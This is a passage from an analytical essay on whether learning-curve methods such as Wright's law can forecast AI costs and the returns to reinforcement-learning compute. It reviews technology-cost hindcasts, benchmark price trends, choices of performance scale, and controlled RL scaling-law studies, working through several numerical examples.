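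Larger datasets exist, but they have been used to study other questions. Wagenvoort and colleagues ran hindcasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and the accuracy of those hindcasts is known. However, they forecast how widely people adopt a technology, which can be predictable even when its cost is not. Greene, Gidden and colleagues use an expanded dataset, Historical Adoption of Technologies, to study how features of technologies and countries affect the speed of adoption. Farmer and Lafond mention work on more than a hundred minerals, whose prices all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. This is useful evidence that many costs do not fall, but it is of little help in judging forecasts of the ones that do.

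*Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's survey of a decade of work at Oxford, lists a 2020 paper by Triulzi, Alstott and Magee on estimating improvement rates from patent data. Such a method can give a rate for any field with enough patents, including fields without a cost record. But the rate is untested as a forecast until someone compares it with measured progress in the following years. Testing an interval also requires a prediction of the error.

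### Experts, energy models and learning curves

The main alternative to a learning curve is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Expert forecasts are also hard to score, because few people repeat a forecast in the same form.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' probability forecasts with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They found six energy technologies for which both expert forecasts and actual costs were available. They made the model forecasts from various past years and checked both kinds of forecast against the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges captured the observed costs better, and their medians were closer. For 2030, the experts generally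 give narrower ranges than the models, which looks like overconfidence given that experts' earlier ranges did worse.

Nearly all the forecasts in this comparison, from both models and experts, underestimated progress, while Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts overestimated it. Correcting for either bias would have made the other worse, so there is no good case yet for shifting the median up or down. CMCC, the Italian climate research centre that announced the results in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, cautions that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. The six energy technologies all benefited from the same decade of climate policy and cheap manufacturing, so they provide fewer than six independent tests.

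Way and colleagues also tested Wright forecasts on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They forecast costs from a series of past years, again using the production that actually followed. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their intervals were also wider because the record was short and volatile. These results are encouraging, but "most" could fall well short of the 95% that such intervals should contain, and solar and wind were already in the older database.

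Nine teams using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and energy system together and inform international climate policy, produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installed solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implies a drop of 23%, but costs fell by about 80%.

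Way and colleagues note that the modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts, but they suspect that the modellers' own constraints were an important reason for the gap. Many of the models include Wright's law, but they also limit how fast solar can spread and set minimum costs, which actual costs have repeatedly fallen below. This is a reason to be cautious about adding a ceiling to an AI forecast because growth "has to stop somewhere". A ceiling may well exist, but a guess at its level can make the forecast less accurate than having no ceiling would.

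Experts may be more useful when they aren't asked to estimate costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate the complexity of a technology's design and its need for customisation, then converted the ratings into learning rates using data from older technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83–100% with actual costs. This method might suit a technology with little record of its own, provided it resembles one of the older technologies.

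### Which technologies got into the database

Most of the database's records come from published work on experience curves. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve when costs have fallen smoothly, so the collection probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias, and they think the traditional 20% saving per doubling almost surely results from which examples early authors studied. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list data selection bias among the field's common faults, alongside overfitting and ad hoc assumptions.

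Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and maize. They judged improvement over each technology's full record, which included the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. The effect on calibration is unclear. A random walk with zero trend can describe a flat cost as easily as one with a negative trend can describe a falling cost, so the dropped technologies might have passed the test too. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the remaining 53 technologies and got similar results, but no half included the 13 they had dropped.

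Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies, like the 13, have costs that stay roughly constant after inflation. Costs can also rise with experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite nuclear reactors as a case where this happened worldwide, although evidence from South Korea suggests that learning is possible with reactors. The hindcasts therefore suggest that if a technology has been improving steadily, its past trend and volatility are a decent guide to its costs over the next decade, but they don't show that a new technology will improve steadily.

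The 53 technologies are also an odd mix for anyone interested in AI. Farmer and Lafond label 39 of them as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end before the oil shocks of the 1970s could disturb them. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

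Technologies whose costs fall faster also tend to have more volatile costs. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.50. The forecast intervals allow for this because the forecaster estimates volatility separately for each technology. But the evidence that the method is calibrated for technologies that improve as fast as AI comes from a handful of histories, most of them from electronics.

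The records are also crude. The database counted each television as one unit even though televisions improved greatly, and some series record prices instead of costs. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would make forecasting easier, so their results are a lower bound on how accurate such forecasts can be. This is a fair argument about random measurement errors, but it doesn't apply if the database is missing the technologies that would have been hardest to forecast.

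### Does production cause the savings?

All these tests measure how well a law predicts cost. A law can predict cost well without describing what would happen if someone changed production, and Wright's law could mislead in two ways.

One problem is reverse causality. Suppose that production has no effect on cost, but that better materials cut the price by 10% a year and each 1% price cut raises sales by 2%. Production then grows by about 20% a year. A forecaster who divides the rate of price change by the rate of production growth will find a Wright exponent of −0.5, or a saving of 29% per doubling, although doubling production would save nothing. RL could easily have the same problem, since its success so far has presumably led developers to spend more on it.

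The other is confounding with time, which Nordhaus stressed in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). As in the milk example, a Wright fit attributes the whole fall in cost to steadily growing experience, even if part of the fall depends only on the date. Suppose the log of cost falls by 0.05 a year regardless of production, and by a further 0.10 for each unit of growth in log experience. If log experience grows by 0.30 a year, the total annual fall is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The fitted exponent is then −0.08/0.30, or −0.27, but the true exponent is −0.10. The forecaster will report a saving of 17% per doubling of experience instead of 7%.

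Hindcasts cannot detect this mistake while growth stays at 0.30, because the wrong exponent gives exactly the right forecast. It matters only when growth changes:

| Growth in log experience per year | True cost after ten years, as share of starting cost | Wright forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 52% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 20% |

The faulty forecast exaggerates the effects of both speeding up and slowing down. For AI, it would lead a company to expect too much from a sudden increase in RL compute. It would also lead a government to expect too much from a limit on compute, since the part of progress that depends only on time would continue under the limit.

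There is some evidence that time matters separately from production. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies before much production. They also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. They say that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not. They found that the forecast errors were compatible with Wright's law, but they did not try to rule out a spurious relationship.

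The best reply is the Second World War study mentioned earlier, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer. Governments would have ordered bombers whether or not the price was falling, which largely removes the problem of reverse causality. The study found that extra demand lowered costs and that a time trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law. Both findings make sense if experience and time each contributed, as in the invented example. The study is good evidence that production affects costs, but it gives much less reason to trust the size of an exponent estimated from steady growth, and wartime aircraft factories are very different from RL.

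Way and colleagues also use experience in Wright's law as a stand-in for things that lower cost, such as research and general effort, without claiming that experience itself does. They prefer Wright's law to Moore's law because it fits "the basic intuition that exerting greater effort induces greater effects". Using this stand-in seems reasonable when all kinds of effort grow together, as they did for solar panels, but it is less safe when only one of them increases. If a developer multiplies RL compute by ten without adding researchers, better tasks or a better pretrained model, a curve fitted to years in which all of these inputs grew will probably overstate the gain.

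## What counts as cost and experience when the technology is AI

An analyst forecasting the price of solar modules can look up past prices and the number of watts installed, and a watt is the same unit in 2019 as in 1976. AI has no comparably stable unit. Developers sell tokens, but a token from a 2026 model can be worth far more than one from a 2023 model, and developers rarely publish how much RL compute they use. An analyst who wants a learning curve for AI therefore has to construct measures of both cost and experience, and reasonable people can construct them quite differently.

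### The price of a fixed capability

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is the closest match to the data in the hindcasts. The analyst picks a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) and a target score, then finds the cheapest way to reach that score with the models on sale at each date. The cost is roughly the number of tokens the model uses times the price per token. This gives a series in dollars, and its logarithm can go straight into the random walk model.

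Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of thought has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that AI's price is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

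In natural logarithms, a 13-fold yearly fall in price is a trend of −2.56, about five times as steep as that of transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that prices that fall faster are also more volatile. Their database can't confirm that this relationship holds for so fast a fall, but if it did, the volatility would be about 1.6, and a typical year's price would differ from the trend by a factor of about five.

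Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the Epoch report. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

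Academic estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. They regress the logarithm of the cost of running a benchmark on the date and the log-odds of the score, so the coefficient on the date gives the trend at a fixed score. They include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the price of inference, adjusted for capability, falls by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a yearly fall of only about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

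These studies cover different periods and measure different things. Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu estimates the typical list price at a given capability across everything on sale. Zhu also prices tokens instead of finished tasks, and the number of tokens a task needs can change greatly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and about 5 million with another that December. The total cost fell roughly threefold, so the price per token nearly tripled. An index of token prices would have shown this improvement as a price rise unless it adjusted correctly for capability.

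Cost per finished task is the better variable for forecasting what people can afford to do with AI. Zhu tried to measure this too and could not establish a decline. However, Zhu had data on only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so the result does not contradict Epoch's.

The rate also varies a lot by task and by score. Gundlach and colleagues report these yearly falls, with 90% intervals:

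| Benchmark | Kind of task | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below one means the price rose, so the software data are consistent with anything from a moderate price increase to a price collapse. Within GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An older analysis by Epoch AI, with data to early 2025, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the target. Epoch now considers that analysis poor evidence, because it did not account for the long outputs of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, and because developers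 may have trained models on the test questions or tuned them to the tests.

Newer price measures share some of the second problem. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, and Epoch notes that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and be more brittle elsewhere. The price of a benchmark score may therefore fall faster than the price of the ability it is supposed to measure.

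These price series also move in steps. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all the improvement comes from new ones. When Zhu tracked the price of each model separately, prices fell only 7% a year. Two of the 18 monthly changes in Zhu's capability-adjusted index account for half of its total decline, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. A handful of important releases therefore supply most of the information in the index, which gives a forecaster less evidence than 18 monthly changes would suggest.

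A more basic limitation is that a score has no price until some model has reached it. An analyst can use a series like Roodman's to forecast when an existing capability will become cheap, which affects how many people will be able to use it, but not when a new capability will appear. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks, by contrast, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. To forecast what more RL compute will make possible, an analyst needs a measure of performance.

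### Scales for performance

Pass rates are the most common measure, but they are the hardest to extrapolate because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute raises a model's pass rate on a benchmark from 20% to 80%, and another hundredfold increase raises it to 98.5%. The first step adds 60 percentage points and the second only 18.5, so returns appear to fall sharply. In log-odds, the model goes from −1.39 to 1.39 and then to 4.18. Each step multiplies the odds of success by about 16, and the gains of 2.77 and 2.80 form an almost straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of compute.

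Which graph is more useful depends on the purpose of the forecast. If the purpose is to predict how many separate tasks the model will complete, the second step adds much less than the first. But if a project needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, and failures are independent, the first step raises the chance of success from almost zero to 11%, and the second raises it to 86%.

Log-odds are unbounded, but guessing and errors in the answer key can limit their range on a benchmark. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, so log-odds level off near 2.9 however much models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this on one benchmark by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing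 rate. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. The correction is sensible, but for scores near the ceiling, the result depends heavily on what ceiling is assumed.

Log-odds are also very noisy near the extremes. On a benchmark of 200 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.02 when the model scores 50%, and by 0.41 when it scores 98.5%. A series that reaches the high nineties will therefore violate the random walk model's assumption of constant volatility, even if the technology improves smoothly.

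Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, come from contests between pairs of players or models. A 400-point gap means that the stronger side has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point gap means a 64% chance. Elo is therefore another log-odds scale, with success defined as beating an opponent. It is unbounded, and some controlled training experiments suggest that it extrapolates better than raw reward. However, only the differences between ratings have a clear meaning. A rating of 1,300 depends entirely on who else is in the pool, so it can't show on its own whether a model can do a particular job.

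Composite indices combine many benchmarks, usually with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. An analyst can then use models tested on both easy old benchmarks and hard new ones to link the two, which keeps the scale usable after any one benchmark has saturated. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it on its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 14 points a year that it reports for reasoning models is therefore 70% of the gap between those two models.

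A learning curve requires accurate distances between models on such a scale, as well as the correct order, and Zhu's results show how fragile those distances can be. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But in the version of the analysis that takes each model's estimated ability at face value, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59% to 32%.

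Task time horizons have the most meaningful unit, an hour of human work, and convert easily into something planners care about. They have no upper limit in principle, but a horizon can be measured only while the test includes tasks that the model fails. Human working time also captures only one aspect of difficulty. Analysts nearly always plot the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

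An invented example shows how time horizons and log-odds can disagree. Suppose that a task consists of equal steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that each generation of models makes half as many mistakes per step as the last:

| Failure rate per step | Pass rate on ten-step tasks | Log-odds | Length of task with 50% success, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | −2.12 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 35% | −0.62 | 6.6 |
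| 5% | 60% | 0.40 | 13.5 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 1.24 | 27.4 |

Task length roughly doubles each time, so its logarithm follows a nearly straight line. The log-odds rise by 1.50, then 1.02, then 0.84, so someone who plotted only the log-odds would report diminishing returns. Novikov describes a similar effect in studies of human and animal learning, where scoring each action as right or wrong can by itself turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one.

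No scale is correct for every purpose. Analysts often choose scales that make lines straight, so a straight line is weak evidence for the scale that produced it. Epoch openly takes logarithms of time horizons for this reason. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the scale before fitting and repeating the forecast on at least one other scale. If log-odds and time horizons give very different predictions for the same tasks, the error bars should include that difference.

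### Measures of experience

For RL, possible counterparts to Wright's count of aeroplanes include the compute used in the largest training run, the industry's cumulative RL compute, the number of training environments, and research effort.

The size of the largest run is the natural choice if performance depends on how much training a particular model received. The cumulative total makes more sense if developers learn from one another's runs, through published methods, staff who change employers and models trained on other models' outputs. When every quantity has grown at the same constant rate for a long time, both choices give the same slope. They come apart when the largest run grows faster than the industry's total, as in these invented figures:

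| Generation | Largest RL run | Cumulative industry RL compute | Log-odds | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50 | −1 | 27% |
| Second | 10 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Third | 100 | 800 | 1 | 73% |

Both variables fit the record perfectly. Log-odds rise by 1.0 for each tenfold increase in the largest run, and by 1.66 for each tenfold increase in the cumulative total. If one company then trains a model with 1,000 units while everyone else stops, the largest-run curve predicts a pass rate of 88%. The cumulative curve predicts 83%, because the total rises only from 800 to 1,800. If companies instead raise the total to 8,000 with many runs of no more than 100 units each, the largest-run curve predicts no change from 73%, and the cumulative curve predicts 93%. Two analysts who used different curves for the same data would therefore give opposite advice to a government considering a cap on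 the size of single runs.

Experience could also be measured by counting environments, each of which is a task or simulated workplace together with a way to check the result. This count is attractive because learners in Novikov's model improve by meeting situations they have not yet mastered, so a thousand different tasks should teach them more than a single task repeated a thousand times. But the count has no stable unit, since a school algebra problem and a simulated company with its own files and email could each count as one. Research effort is also hard to count in consistent units, and headcounts become less informative as AI does more of the research.

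Compute is easier to count, but public figures cover all AI computation rather than RL alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year. Given Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in price, the Wright exponent would be −2.8 if cumulative compute grew at the first rate, a saving of 86% per doubling, and −1.85 if it grew at the second, a saving of 72%. Both savings are several times the traditional 20%. Much of the fall in price probably has other causes that happened to advance over the same years, so it would be rash to conclude that doubling the world's stock of chips makes AI four or seven times cheaper.

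Run size is the best of these variables for predicting the effect of ten times more RL compute, because it is the one a developer would change. It is also the furthest from the variable Wright used, which raises a doubt about the whole comparison.

### Two kinds of curve in one series

Some people who follow AI forecasting object that industrial learning curves and compute scaling measure different things. A factory's learning curve shows the producer getting better at making the same product. The proper equivalent in AI would be the cost per token plotted against the number of tokens served. On this view, a larger training run is a larger input, and getting a better result from it requires no experience.

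The objection is right about scaling curves. But the series that people usually want to extrapolate runs through the best models of successive generations, which had both more compute and better methods. In its simplest form,

performance = β(log C + log A)

where C is compute and A is the efficiency of the method, so that A = 10 means that the method needs a tenth of the original compute for the same result. A scaling curve measures β. A line through the generations measures

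β(1 + growth in log A / growth in log C)

If β is 0.6 per tenfold increase, and each generation brings ten times more compute and 3.2 times more efficiency (half an order of magnitude), the line through the generations has a slope of 0.9. If one generation instead gets a hundredfold increase in compute while methods improve at the usual pace, the true gain is 1.5. The line through the generations predicts 1.8, which is 0.3 too high, and a scaling curve with a frozen method predicts 1.2, which is 0.3 too low. An analyst who has both could at least bracket the true gain.

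In practice, A partly depends on C because developers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. Over several years, extra compute may therefore produce more than β implies, but a company that only enlarges its next run will not get that benefit in time.

### When algorithms and compute improve together

A regression could estimate the effects of compute and algorithms separately if the two had varied independently enough, but there has been little such variation recently. According to Epoch's study of capability trends, developers used more inference compute, did more RL and began producing reasoning models over the same few months. The study's data cannot show which change was responsible for the faster progress that followed. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated effect is about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs.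 Even without this correlation, five or ten models would be too few for precise estimates.

Spending on inference also makes progress harder to measure. Among the models that Gundlach and colleagues consider efficient for their price, log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. Almost half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. But controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set new records, so the result depends on which models the analyst includes.

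Gundlach and colleagues also try to isolate the effect of algorithms. They use prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the assumption that competition keeps those prices close to cost. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond falls 4.6-fold a year for these models. Hardware prices fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4, and dividing this out leaves a factor of about 3.2. They attribute the remainder to algorithmic progress, which they define to include better training data. But the remainder would also include the effect of extra training compute. If a developer gives a small model ten times as much RL and it then matches a larger one, the price of that score falls, and they would count the saving as algorithmic progress.

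New methods can also change the slope of a scaling curve. Epoch's newsletter on inference costs cites an experiment in which a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in compute, though at much smaller scales than leading developers use. When the slope changes, there is no longer a single answer to how much of the progress came from compute.

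Suppose two methods perform equally at 1 unit of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.5 with the old method and by 1.0 with the new one. A developer moves from the old method at 10 units to the new method at 100, for a total gain of 1.5. If the method changes first, it adds 0.5 and the extra compute adds 1.0. If compute increases first, it adds 0.5 and the new method adds 1.0. Compute therefore accounts for two-thirds or one-third of the gain, depending on the order, and both figures are correct.

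A business-as-usual forecast doesn't need to separate the effects of compute and methods. To forecast the effect of changing just one of them, an analyst needs results from runs in which only one changed.

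## Performance against compute inside controlled training runs

Several groups have done RL runs in which only compute changes. They fix the model, the problems and the training method, and record the pass rate as compute accumulates. This produces a scaling curve in the strict sense, which researchers can test much as others have tested cost forecasts, by fitting a formula to the early part of a run and comparing its predictions with the rest.

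### A curve with a ceiling

The largest of these studies used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. For the average pass rate R after C GPU-hours they use

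R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. When compute equals Cmid, the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of its eventual gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around Cmid.

Rearranging the formula gives (R − R0)/(A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B. The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, and each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^B. If B is 1, the model has made half of its total gain at Cmid, two-thirds at twice Cmid and four-fifths at four times Cmid. The curve is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute on a log-odds scale that runs from R0 to A instead of from 0% to 100%.

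Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645. They then trained to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores stayed close to the curve. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, where they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, got a ceiling of 0.71, and checked the fit at 45,000. Across three repeats of one shorter run, the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

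These forecasts were accurate, but they were easier than the compute figures suggest. According to the fitted parameters (B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most about three percentage points to performance, and a forecast of no change would have missed by no more than that. For Scout, the corresponding figures are 90% and 98%, or about six points at most. Khatri and colleagues could estimate the ceilings accurately because their data already included most of the curve's bend, but that also left little improvement to forecast.

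The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of formula. The power law usually used in pretraining, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. That is clearly wrong for a model that levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the saturating curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas become the same at high compute, so the error comes from the early part of the run, where a power law has the wrong shape. Discarding more of the early data would help, but the whole fit uses only about 75 evaluations.

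### Ceilings that move

A fitted ceiling applies to one model trained in one way, and the clearest example is a fix to numerical precision. In large RL systems, some chips generate the attempts and others update the model, using different software. The two sets of chips compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training step depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues switched to more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

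That is more than four times their margin of error. The 0.52 may well have been an accurate estimate of the old recipe's final performance, but it was a poor forecast of what RL could do with that model, and more data from the old recipe would not have improved that forecast.

The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when combined with the other improvements, although it did help Scout. A forecaster who summed gains measured one at a time would therefore overestimate their combined effect.

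Other changes raised the ceiling but slowed the run down:

| Setup | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per update instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer outputs (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

By these figures, the standard recipe has made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the recipe with larger batches only 21%. A developer who compared raw scores at that point would probably pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues see their method mainly as a way to find out which recipes are worth scaling up, and less as a way to predict any particular score.

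A smooth curve also can't be used to predict a collapse. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of its outputs reached the length limit. The good forecasts all come from recipes that stayed stable, a selection effect similar to the one in the cost database, where Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had improved.

### The straight-line alternative

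Other researchers plot the pass rate against the logarithm of compute and draw a straight line:

R = Rref + b·log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the pass rate at a reference level of compute, Cref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount b to the pass rate. The line can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed 100%. But any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and in the middle of the saturating curve that stretch is quite long.

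Suppose a model follows the saturating curve with R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000, and a forecaster has seen its scores at 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. These scores lie exactly on a line that rises by 0.12 with each fourfold increase in compute, or about 0.20 with each tenfold increase. The last column shows a different saturating curve, with a ceiling of 1.00, B = 0.65 and Cmid = 67,500.

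| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 0.60 | Straight line | Curve with ceiling 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 80,000 | 0.556 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 160,000 | 0.576 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 640,000 | 0.594 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The line is 2.4 points above the true curve at twice the compute in the data, 6.4 points above at four times, and 17 points above at sixteen times. Benchmark noise could easily hide the first gap. The curve with a ceiling of 1.00 misses the three known scores by no more than about two points, yet ends up 26 points too high. With two-point errors in the scores, the data fit both a model that has nearly finished improving and one that will eventually solve everything.

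Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which time each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

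Over the first 200 steps, the two laws fitted almost equally well, differing by less than 0.04 in R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) on each of five benchmarks. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run fell increasingly below it. The earlier fits would not have helped predict this, because the saturating curve had fitted better on four of the five benchmarks for the mathematics run and on only three for the mixed run.

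Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics benchmarks in both runs, but more erratic for coding and planning. Predicting benchmark scores was a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues set, because they measured progress on problems held back from the training set. It is also closer to what forecasters usually want to know, which is how well a model will do on tasks it was not trained on.

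The fitted ceilings were even less stable than the forecasts. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had risen from 29.4% to 36.7% by step 200, which was 38% of the way to the first ceiling but 85% of the way to the second. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

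They also derive both laws from a simplified mathematical model in which RL gradually shifts probability towards strategies that work. In this model, both laws are approximations whose error grows roughly as the square of the range they cover. The theory therefore explains why both fit well over a short range, but it doesn't justify relying on either over a long one.

In April 2026, Meta published training curves for Muse Spark, one of its commercial models. Cheng and colleagues describe the curves as showing training scores that rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This is some evidence that returns at a large developer had not yet flattened. But training scores can overstate progress on new problems, and steps usually take more compute as a model's outputs get longer. Fitting a straight line to a finished run also doesn't test whether the line could have forecast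 the results.

### Wright's law for failures

A third law concerns the failure rate. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use

log L = −k·log C + E

where L is the share of problems that the model fails, k is the learning efficiency and E is a constant for each model. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so this is Wright's law with failures in place of cost. It has no ceiling below 100%. Cheng and colleagues group it with the straight-line law, but the two give different forecasts. Fitted to the three scores in the invented example, the failure law misses none of them by more than a point, and it gives 0.61 at 160,000 GPU-hours, between the straight line and the true curve.

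Tan and colleagues trained 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They found that k rises with the number of parameters N, but levels off:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the limit of k, and a model with N0 parameters has a k of half that limit. The formula, estimated from models with up to 32 billion parameters, was used to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The first steps of each run were also used to predict its later part. Both kinds of prediction matched the results with R² above 0.99, and the same formulas fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. Above 32 billion parameters, the gain in k from a larger model became small.

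A power law with no ceiling is hard to reconcile with the run that levelled off near 0.65. The two results most likely differ because Tan and colleagues stopped training much earlier. At their batch size, one pass through 50,000 problems takes about 100 training steps, whereas the longest run of Khatri and colleagues took 7,400. A power law and a saturating curve can look the same over such a short range.

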